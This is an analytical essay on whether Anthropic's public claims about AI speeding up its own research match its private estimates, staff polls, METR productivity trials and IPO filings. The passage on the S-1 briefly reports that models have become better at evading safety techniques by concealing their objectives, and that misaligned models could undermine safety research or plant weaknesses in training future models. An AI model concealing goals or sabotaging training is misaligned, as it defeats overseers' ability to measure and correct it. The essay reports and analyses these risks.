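Here *L* is how many times faster the staff work. If AI really made everyone at Anthropic eight times faster at everything, AI would improve about 2.4 times as fast. A fourfold gain would make it improve about 1.75 times as fast. Redwood's guess for *L* was only about 1.55, which would make progress roughly 20 per cent faster. The exponent is also a guess, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, an eightfold gain would make AI improve between 1.6 and 3.2 times as fast.

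Anthropic was more conservative than Redwood about how much productivity gains speed up progress. It thought doubling the speed of progress would take a boost about ten times larger than the fourfold one its staff reported, whereas Redwood thought about 5.3 times would be enough. So Anthropic's technical report gave a lower estimate of AI's effect on progress than an outside critic would have, while its public essay opened with the eightfold figure. Different writers with different purposes could produce that contrast without anyone planning it.

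### From the essay to the headlines

Favaro and Clark wanted companies and governments to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI. On CNN, Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal but no brake. They expected Anthropic to use the option if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Nobody has yet built a system for verifying this, and they promised to help build one.

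The first headlines went further than the essay. *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (Wheatley, 2026) was published the day the essay appeared. Nolan explained the conditions for a pause, but under a headline in which Anthropic urged "a global pause on development". Stan (2026) had a more accurate headline on the page itself, which was that the world "needs a plan to hit the brakes". The shorter title written for sharing, *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause*, replaced the plan with a call for a pause.

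Other changes made the danger sound closer. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), described the latest models as "beginning to show signs they could escape human control". The essay mentions rare misbehaviour in current models, but treats loss of control as a risk of future ones. Favaro and Clark also wrote that AI "could" become able to build its successor, but Axios opened its report by saying that it soon "will" be able to.

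Two local television stations' websites ran the same story by the CNN reporter Chris Isidore under different headlines, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* and *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026). The second headline added a call for a "global freeze", although Isidore had written only that companies should consider slowing down or pausing.

Two weeks later, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) said the essay had warned of RSI "within two years". The essay contains no such date. Amodei and Clark had given dates elsewhere, so the writer may have combined their forecasts with the essay.

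Nobody had to plan these changes. If a caveat has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each retelling, it has only a 34 per cent chance of surviving three. But these changes all made the story more dramatic, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have made it duller. News outlets have their own reasons to exaggerate, such as competing for readers, so the headlines aren't good evidence of what Anthropic intended. An accurate summary was possible, as Quartz (2026) reported in its opening sentence that Anthropic had called for a mechanism to let developers and governments slow down or pause together.

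ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, corrected the headlines but blamed Anthropic for them. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that the company was deliberately vague so that worried people and investors could each hear what they wanted. As evidence, it quotes Clark telling CNN that Anthropic was "going to keep building" its technology. ControlAI made its case look stronger by leaving out the rest of his answer, which a reader supplied in a reply to the version on the forum LessWrong. In the omitted part, Clark wished for a brake pedal and imagined the industry taking its foot "off the gas".

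### Can emphasis be defended?

Every writer has to choose what to leave out of a summary and how to open an essay, so it is fairer to check whether those choices lean the same way than to treat each one as a trick. One of Anthropic's choices leaned towards caution. Its leaders had previously estimated that Claude wrote at least 90 per cent of the company's code, but Favaro and Clark used a stricter measure, which gave more than 80 per cent. Most of the other choices made progress towards RSI look faster or more certain.

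A warning is also useful only if it reaches people. Clark told Axios that Anthropic had always found it best to "socialize the concept" and give people a sense of what was coming. An essay that opened with an estimate of "less than twice as fast" would probably have had fewer readers. This is a good reason to make a warning vivid but a weaker reason to use a misleading number, because people need to know the size and timing of a risk to choose a response. A government that expects RSI within two years might demand an immediate halt, while one that expects it in ten could build the means of verification first.

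The best defence of the essay is that Favaro and Clark wanted to change what people do. Clark told Euronews (2026) that "it's a choice" whether companies let AI reach the point of improving itself unchecked. If a forecast persuades people to prevent what it predicts, it will turn out wrong. Companies willing to pause only if their rivals do also need to tell each other so, and a public essay is one way to do that. However, telling rivals that RSI is close may make them hurry, and reports of a pause that Anthropic hadn't called for could make its actual proposal look insincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, didn't think the essay was "a genuine call to slow down". In Outlook Business, Marcus accused Anthropic of wanting people to discuss an option it doesn't plan to take,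 an accusation that better fits what the essay proposes. Nobody can check whether he is right unless the other companies offer to stop.

### When does emphasis become deception?

A useful test is whether the speaker would agree with what the listener ends up believing. For the June essay, most of the answers are in Anthropic's own statements.

| What a reader might conclude | Would Anthropic accept it? |
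|---|---|
| Claude writes most of the company's new code | Yes |
| Its engineers are eight times as productive | No, the essay calls this an overstatement |
| AI has made overall progress several times faster | Not by its April estimate of less than double |
| Full RSI could come within a few years | Probably |
| Anthropic wants every company to pause now | No, it wants the option to pause |

An honest speaker can fail the test, since listeners can misunderstand even a careful statement. Emphasis becomes deception when the speaker expects the listener to form a belief the speaker thinks is false, and goes ahead because that belief is useful. The speaker's response once the mistake is public therefore helps show whether it was deception. Anthropic didn't write the headlines about a pause, and Clark described the proposal accurately on television. But the company put the eightfold figure in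 its own introduction, so it can't blame reporters for that. Still, it printed the caveat in the main text, where any reporter could find it, so the essay looks more like amplification than deception. Anthropic didn't answer when Scientific American asked about the criticism that it had overstated what its systems can do.

Researchers could apply the test more strictly by showing people the essay's introduction and asking how much faster AI makes overall progress at Anthropic. Favaro and Clark would separately state the range they consider accurate. If most readers gave answers well above that range, the introduction would have misled them, even if every sentence in it was true.

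But the test only compares the listener's belief with the speaker's. If motivated reasoning or selection has already inflated Clark's forecast, he could pass the test by convincing everyone that there is a 60 per cent chance of RSI by the end of 2028, even though that estimate would be too high.

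## Do people inside AI companies overestimate how much AI speeds them up?

When researchers timed experienced programmers working with AI in 2025, the programmers believed it was speeding them up, but it was slowing them down. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the staff of an AI company, whose estimates of their own speedup are far higher. They probably overestimate it too, but newer tools do seem to save people a lot of time, so it is hard to say how much they overestimate.

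### Sixteen programmers and a clock

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran the trial on tools from the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers chose 246 tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

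Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 per cent. Afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20 per cent, but they had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI. The slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent, but even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from the speedup they believed they had. Taking 20 per cent less time means working 1.25 times as fast, and taking 19 per cent longer means working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

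These programmers had no stake in an AI company, and METR paid them by the hour. People can therefore misjudge AI's effect on their work without any financial motive. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer has to imagine how long the task would have taken by hand. Work that takes less effort may also feel quicker.

The slowdown METR measured is now out of date. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that citing the result three months later would be a mistake, because the models had already improved so much. The same participant had kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. METR had much more trouble with developers withholding tasks when it tried to repeat the experiment.

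### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that this time AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay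 from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent under assumptions that favoured a high figure, compared with about 6 per cent in METR's data as a whole.

These programmers turned down $50 an hour rather than work without AI, which is good evidence that they believed in their tools but weaker evidence that the tools made them faster. One participant compared going back to the old way to walking across the city after getting used to taking an Uber, but people sometimes choose a ride because it's easier, even when walking would be faster.

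As of May 2026, METR's first trial was the only study METR knew of that had measured the same people's beliefs and performance in the same terms. The best evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them therefore comes from 16 programmers using tools that are now very old. Those programmers had only moderate experience with AI, while Anthropic's staff use it all day. The staff's experience could make them better judges of AI's effects, but nobody has checked whether it does.

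### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic has asked its employees about their productivity several times. In late 2025 it asked fewer than 20 heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, and the median answer was that the model doubled their output. In a March 2026 poll, the median answer was fourfold. Anthropic said it took the fourfold figure seriously and found it consistent with its experience of the model.

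Taken literally, that is an enormous claim. One interpretation, suggested by Redwood Research, is that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all its AI tools but its technical employees became four times as fast at thinking, writing and meetings as well as coding.

By October, the average speedup that Anthropic staff reported from the company's best internal model had reached about twelvefold. They gave their estimates by emoji vote in informal Slack polls about their own work. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR reported the polls in its assessment of Anthropic but treated them as very loose evidence. A few enthusiasts can pull up an average like this. If eight people vote for fivefold and two vote for fortyfold, the average is twelvefold. Colleagues can also normally see who left which emoji on Slack, so a researcher who gets little out of the model would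 have to admit it in front of them.

Better models may explain part of the rise from two to four to twelve. But the polls asked different people different questions and summarised the answers differently, so they don't show how fast the gain has grown.

Anthropic's staff have also answered a survey in which the convenient answer was that a model couldn't do much. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, relying mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR published a critique in May, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so the survey couldn't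 distinguish 15 people who each saw a 40 per cent chance from 15 who each saw a 1 per cent chance. Staff could also see from the survey's title that it concerned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the other eleven. Four of them then moved to the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic's summary said that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

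METR's complaints about the wording and the follow-up all concern pressure to make the model look less capable, which doesn't fit the simple theory that employees with valuable shares always talk up their models. Staff may lean towards whatever answer a question suggests, and asking them how much faster they have become suggests that the answer should be a large number.

### Faster at what?

Even accurate answers to the October polls wouldn't measure how fast AI is improving, because Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI makes half the work on a research project twelve times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times faster. Staff could therefore be right about their twelvefold gain even if Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated.

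This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The extra experiments speed up research if some of the ideas are good and the company has the computing power to test them.

People may also use AI to do more low-value work. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on her main project. With AI she does the same work in 30 hours, and spends the other ten making charts and dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, her week's output would have taken 130 hours, so she can honestly say that she works more than three times as fast. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only as much to the project as four hours of her old work, her output is only 10 per cent more valuable.

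METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count tasks they would never have done by hand, as the researcher with the dashboards does.

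Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its first trial, though the trial's participants were mostly different people doing different work. METR recruited many of the survey's respondents through its own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied.

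METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, and METR leans towards the explanation that they corrected for the error it revealed. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do. Telling people about their bias made no difference in the lawsuit experiments, but people may be more convinced when the error is measured in others much like themselves.

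### Where the extra code goes

Two studies from 2026 measured programmers' output instead of asking them about it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (code changes that colleagues have accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group.

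A developer's output rose by only about 12 per cent when they first used AI, but it kept growing with practice, and in the tenth month the company roughly reached its target. The new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. They also didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes later. This result is much more favourable to AI than METR's first trial, but the two are compatible, because the gain was concentrated in newer code and barely present in old code, and the programmers in the trial had been working on mature projects.

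As a result, each code reviewer at the company had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The researchers could not assign AI to developers at random, so they are unsure how much of the gain it caused. Pull requests were also the company's official target, which gave developers a reason to produce more of them, useful or not. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so its eightfold rise is less open to that objection.

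The other study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), followed code further towards its users. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

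| What the developer produces | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. A developer who judged her productivity by how much code she produced would greatly overestimate the gain. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare the software for release. They also looked at four app stores, where the number of new apps had risen but people's total use of them in their first three months had not. The new apps may be worse, or users may need more time to find them. The study doesn't cover most of the software that companies write for their own use, which includes the code AI researchers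 write for experiments.

Anthropic's own data show a similar bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Individual employees produced more as they took up new tools. But even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and some had started building tools to keep track of it.

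### How large might the error be?

The amount of code can give a rough check on what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported in June. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that their output depends on code and everything else in this way:

research output = √code × √everything else

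If code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes that researchers use their time sensibly. If their other work had strictly limited how much code they could use, they would have stopped at twice the old amount. They wrote eight times as much, which suggests that the extra code was worth something to them.

Kwa admits that Anthropic's researchers may write some of their code because coding with AI is fun. AI also tends to use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers his estimate to about two. His best guess is that coding by AI agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

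On that estimate, the fourfold figure from the March poll was too high by a factor of 1.6, close to the 1.5 in METR's first trial. If AI was also helping with work other than coding, as it probably was, the staff overestimated by less. Redwood's guess for the same period was a gain of about 1.55, which would put the staff's overestimate at a factor of 2.6. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest a lower number than Kwa's. Kwa's method treats extra code as a sign of extra research, but the developers on GitHub wrote 17 times as much code for 1.3 times as many releases.

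Outsiders can also discount these reports too heavily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic either. A company's progress isn't the same as one person's productivity, but METR's surprise makes it a little more likely that METR's staff had overcorrected when they gave the lowest answers in their own survey.

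## Do private documents and legal filings match the public claims?

A company that knowingly exaggerates how fast its AI is improving still needs an honest figure for its own planning, so its leaders should make weaker claims in private documents than in public. If they believe their public claims, the two should roughly match. A match wouldn't rule out motivated reasoning or selection, since both produce beliefs that people also hold in private.

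Few private documents about recursive self-improvement have become public. In the most relevant one, Anthropic's private estimate was stronger than its public one, the opposite of what we would expect if the company were knowingly exaggerating. But Anthropic had a reason to keep that public claim modest.

### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes its two conditions on her blog (Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The first is that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI's own work plausibly explains the speedup, rather than, say, a faster increase in computing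 power. Crossing the threshold would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The models Anthropic assessed included "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which the company didn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

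METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

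The public sentence wasn't a lie, since Anthropic thought it more likely true than false. But suppose "plausible" meant a 30 per cent chance that it was false. A forecaster who saw a 30 per cent chance of rain wouldn't normally tell people only that it will stay dry. Readers could easily have assumed the margin was comfortable, while Anthropic privately thought it was narrow and might already be gone.

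In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's investigation or see the unredacted findings, thinks METR's later measurements put Anthropic over the threshold. Outsiders can't fully check either view because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

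### Big for investors, small for safety

Investors reward a company for saying that AI has greatly accelerated its research, but the company's own safety policy imposes new obligations if the speedup is large enough. A company that adjusted its claims to suit each audience would therefore make bolder claims to shareholders than in a risk report, and the August wording fits that pattern.

Honest caution could also explain it. Researchers often decline to announce a result they privately think plausible, and a company would look foolish if it said its research had become twice as fast and then had to retract the claim. But Anthropic's risk reports have tended towards modest claims before. The February report relied on a staff survey whose wording favoured low estimates of the model's abilities, and METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its finding of very low risk.

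The strength of the August gap as evidence of Anthropic's sincerity depends on this second incentive. A reader might start out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic believes its claims about acceleration or knowingly inflates them. Suppose she guesses that a sincere company's private estimate would be stronger than its public one 40 per cent of the time, and an exaggerating company's only 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and her confidence that Anthropic is sincere should rise from 50 to 80 per cent. But because of the threshold, even a company that exaggerates to investors would want a low number in a risk report. If she raises the 10 per cent to 30 to account for this, her confidence rises only to 57 per cent.

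A better check is to compare what Anthropic told investors and the public about roughly the same quantity. Anthropic amended its share-offering document on 2 November 2026. According to Rijo, it warned investors in the new text that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration.

| Date in 2026 | Audience | Anthropic's position on how much AI speeds up its progress |
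|---|---|---|
| April | Public | Less than twofold |
| August | Public | Not yet twofold |
| August | METR, in private | Just under twofold, plausibly more |
| Late September | Public | At least 1.5-fold, according to Mowshowitz |
| 2 November | Investors | May imminently meet the definition |

Anthropic claimed no more to investors than it had privately told METR in August, and if anything it claimed less. It had told METR that it had plausibly passed the threshold, but it told investors only that it might be about to reach it. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic wasn't inventing the acceleration to sell shares.

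The private report is still a weaker test than an overheard conversation, because Anthropic wrote it knowing that METR would read it and publish an opinion. A company that was exaggerating would have been more careful in such a document than in a message between colleagues. Mowshowitz has backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, so that legislators could see METR's unredacted findings and whatever else Amodei and his staff know.

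He also thinks people should have expected METR's findings to match the public claims, because insiders had been "shouting from the rooftops" that their private information pointed to short timelines. Brinsa reports that in September, Amodei named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. After METR published, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. His agreement adds little to the document itself, because it would have been awkward for him to disagree with evaluators who had read his company's own estimate.

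### Who gets the credit for Mythos

Anthropic had faced the same conflict in April, when it released the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The size of the recent speed-up on Anthropic's internal index of AI capability depended on which earlier model the company took as the turning point. Progress was 1.86 times as fast as the old trend under one choice and 4.28 times as fast under another.

Since the second figure is well above 2, the size of the jump alone couldn't show that Anthropic was below its threshold. The cause also mattered, and Anthropic wrote that the gains it could identify came from human research. It had interviewed the people who made the advances and confirmed that the earlier, less capable AI models available at the time had not helped significantly.

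Anthropic had a chart that seemed to show AI progress speeding up, just as its staff were reporting that Mythos made them four times as productive. It credited the apparent speedup to people rather than to Claude. That counts against the simplest version of the view that its claims are marketing, because a company that wanted above all to sell the idea of self-improving AI would have been tempted to credit Claude.

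Anthropic's crediting of people rather than Claude is weaker evidence of sincerity given the threshold for extra rules, because crediting Claude would have brought the company closer to it. A human breakthrough is also hardly bad news for investors. Anthropic admitted that its interviews were its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because describing the advances would have revealed research secrets. It did give outside reviewers more detail.

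By the autumn, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. Brinsa writes that one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Such disagreement would be unlikely if the company had successfully coached its employees to promote RSI.

### Emails from before there was anything to sell

The most candid private documents about AI companies come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024, accusing the company and Altman of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The dispute made public years of emails and notes whose writers had little reason to expect that outsiders would read them.

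In May 2015, several months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, about a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time, usually by improving itself. Sutskever worried that if OpenAI published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could build an unsafe AI that would take off this way.

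OpenAI had no product and no outside shareholders at the time, so these emails are good evidence that its founders took very powerful AI seriously before they could make money from saying so.

The same email from Sutskever also does not match the public commitment to sharing research that OpenAI made at its launch. Sutskever told his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI released the email in March 2024 to show that Musk had known of the plan and agreed with it.

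In private notes from late 2017, Brockman wrote that he couldn't say the founders were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a company three months later "it was a lie". OpenAI answered that Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The memo dealt with how Altman treated his executives, so it bears on his general candour more than on his forecasts.

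Private documents can evidently show that people said one thing and thought another, but the mismatches here were about openness and money rather than the power of AI. That makes it harder to believe that the founders were only pretending about the technology. However, lawyers on each side chose the extracts that helped them, and the emails are about ten years old, so they aren't evidence of what Altman and Pachocki privately expect to have by March 2028.

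### What Anthropic told investors

The Miami Herald had proposed checking whether Anthropic's June warning about self-improving AI would appear in its public offering document. The company released that document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October.

Anthropic's S-1 filing retains the warning about AI self-improvement. The Chinese business site Huxiu counted nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself, and found recursive self-improvement among the subjects (*Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that its models produce more and more of its code and "increasingly perform our research", including safety research. Misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of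 future models.

The risk factor is close to what Favaro and Clark wrote in June, but milder than the investor video that followed in November, in which Anthropic promised that Claude would find ways to save computing power "entirely by itself". The two don't contradict each other, because the video was about the future and the risk factor was mainly about the present, but an investor who watched only the video would have got a more exciting picture.

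Anthropic also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

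Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", which he equates with RSI. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. If he has read the filing correctly, RSI is more than publicity, because the company has made it central to a document for which investors can sue it. However, a plan to achieve RSI isn't evidence that it is near. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too, the same condition that Favaro and Clark set in their essay.

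He was less impressed by the warnings, which he thought downplayed the danger "quite a lot". He complained that existential risk comes up only briefly and that Anthropic tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. But Nolan called them perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company preparing to go public. Both reactions make sense, because the warnings are extraordinary by the standards of a normal company but restrained compared with Amodei's public estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity.

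Anthropic's legal language about the danger of AI was weaker than its chief executive's public statements. Deliberate exaggeration in public would explain the difference, but so would lawyers editing a document meant to sell shares. A frightening number might put buyers off, and the company couldn't easily defend Amodei's personal estimate in court.

### Why over-warning is cheap

Risk factors take up nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

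A warning about AI in a legal filing is weak evidence that the company believes it. Shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a risk that comes true, but nobody loses anything if it includes one that doesn't. A lawyer who privately thought human extinction by AI was a fantasy might still advise a company to mention it, particularly when the chief executive keeps bringing it up in interviews. If a company that believed in the danger had a 95 per cent chance of including the warning, and one that didn't had an 80 per cent chance because its staff had talked about it in public, the warning would raise a 50 per cent estimate that the company believes it to just 54 per cent.

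Specific statements are better evidence than general ones. The sentence Anthropic added on 2 November refers to internal estimates and to a public definition, so nobody could have copied it from another company's filing. Anthropic's lawyers must have thought the estimates were real and that investors might care about them.

They may have added it partly because METR, which had finished its investigation on 29 October, was about to publish its view that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Silence would have looked bad a week later. American courts have also found that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue that argument against Facebook, which had warned that others might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge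 Analytica already had. If Cotra is right that Anthropic had passed its threshold before it filed the amendment, "may imminently meet" was an understatement.

### Sincere opinions and American law

On 17 November, Anthropic said in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in all. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of such shares can sue the company if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can recover losses of up to the offering price.

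But a forecast that AI will soon build its successor is an opinion. The Supreme Court explained how section 11 applies to opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued the company.

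The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But anyone who gives an opinion also states as fact that he holds it, so a company that writes "we believe" without believing it has made a false statement. A sincere opinion can also mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or after its lawyers have advised the opposite. A company doesn't have to mention every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's disagreement.

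Suppose Anthropic wrote in a prospectus, "We believe that AI will soon be able to design its own successor." If a memo showed that the directors had agreed this was decades away, the company would have misstated its belief. If the directors believed the statement but left out a series of failed internal tests, investors could argue that the opinion lacked the basis it seemed to have. If the directors believed it, had good evidence and turned out to be wrong, investors would have no case under section 11.

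The judges treated whether a belief was sincere, whether evidence supported it, and whether it was true as separate questions, as anyone assessing claims about RSI has to. Their rule wouldn't catch every inflated belief. If a company attracted and kept only people who interpreted the same ambiguous experiments hopefully, its files might contain no contrary opinion to disclose.

Vague claims are safer still, because courts dismiss suits over "puffery", statements so general that no reasonable investor would rely on them. A judge might well call "glimpses" or "early signs" of self-improvement puffery, but it would be harder to dismiss a claim tied to a definition, such as a doubling of the rate of progress. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to remove the details that would let outsiders check a forecast, even if the executive who made it is honest.

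A 1995 statute gives extra protection to forecasts by companies already on the stock market. An investor who sues over a forecast generally loses if meaningful warnings accompanied it, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The statute excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, and this exclusion seems to cover both Anthropic's prospectus and its investor video. Judges can still reject a claim about a forecast in an offering if specific warnings accompany it, so the long risk section can also help protect Anthropic from lawsuits.

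The exclusion suggests a later test, because executives of a newly listed company can make bolder forecasts at less legal risk once it gains the statutory protection. If Anthropic's predictions about RSI became much bolder at that point while its research continued at the same speed, that would suggest the company had limited its predictions because it feared lawsuits rather than because it had doubts. If motivated reasoning were shaping the predictions, they should become more modest instead, since employees who can sell their shares have less need to believe them.

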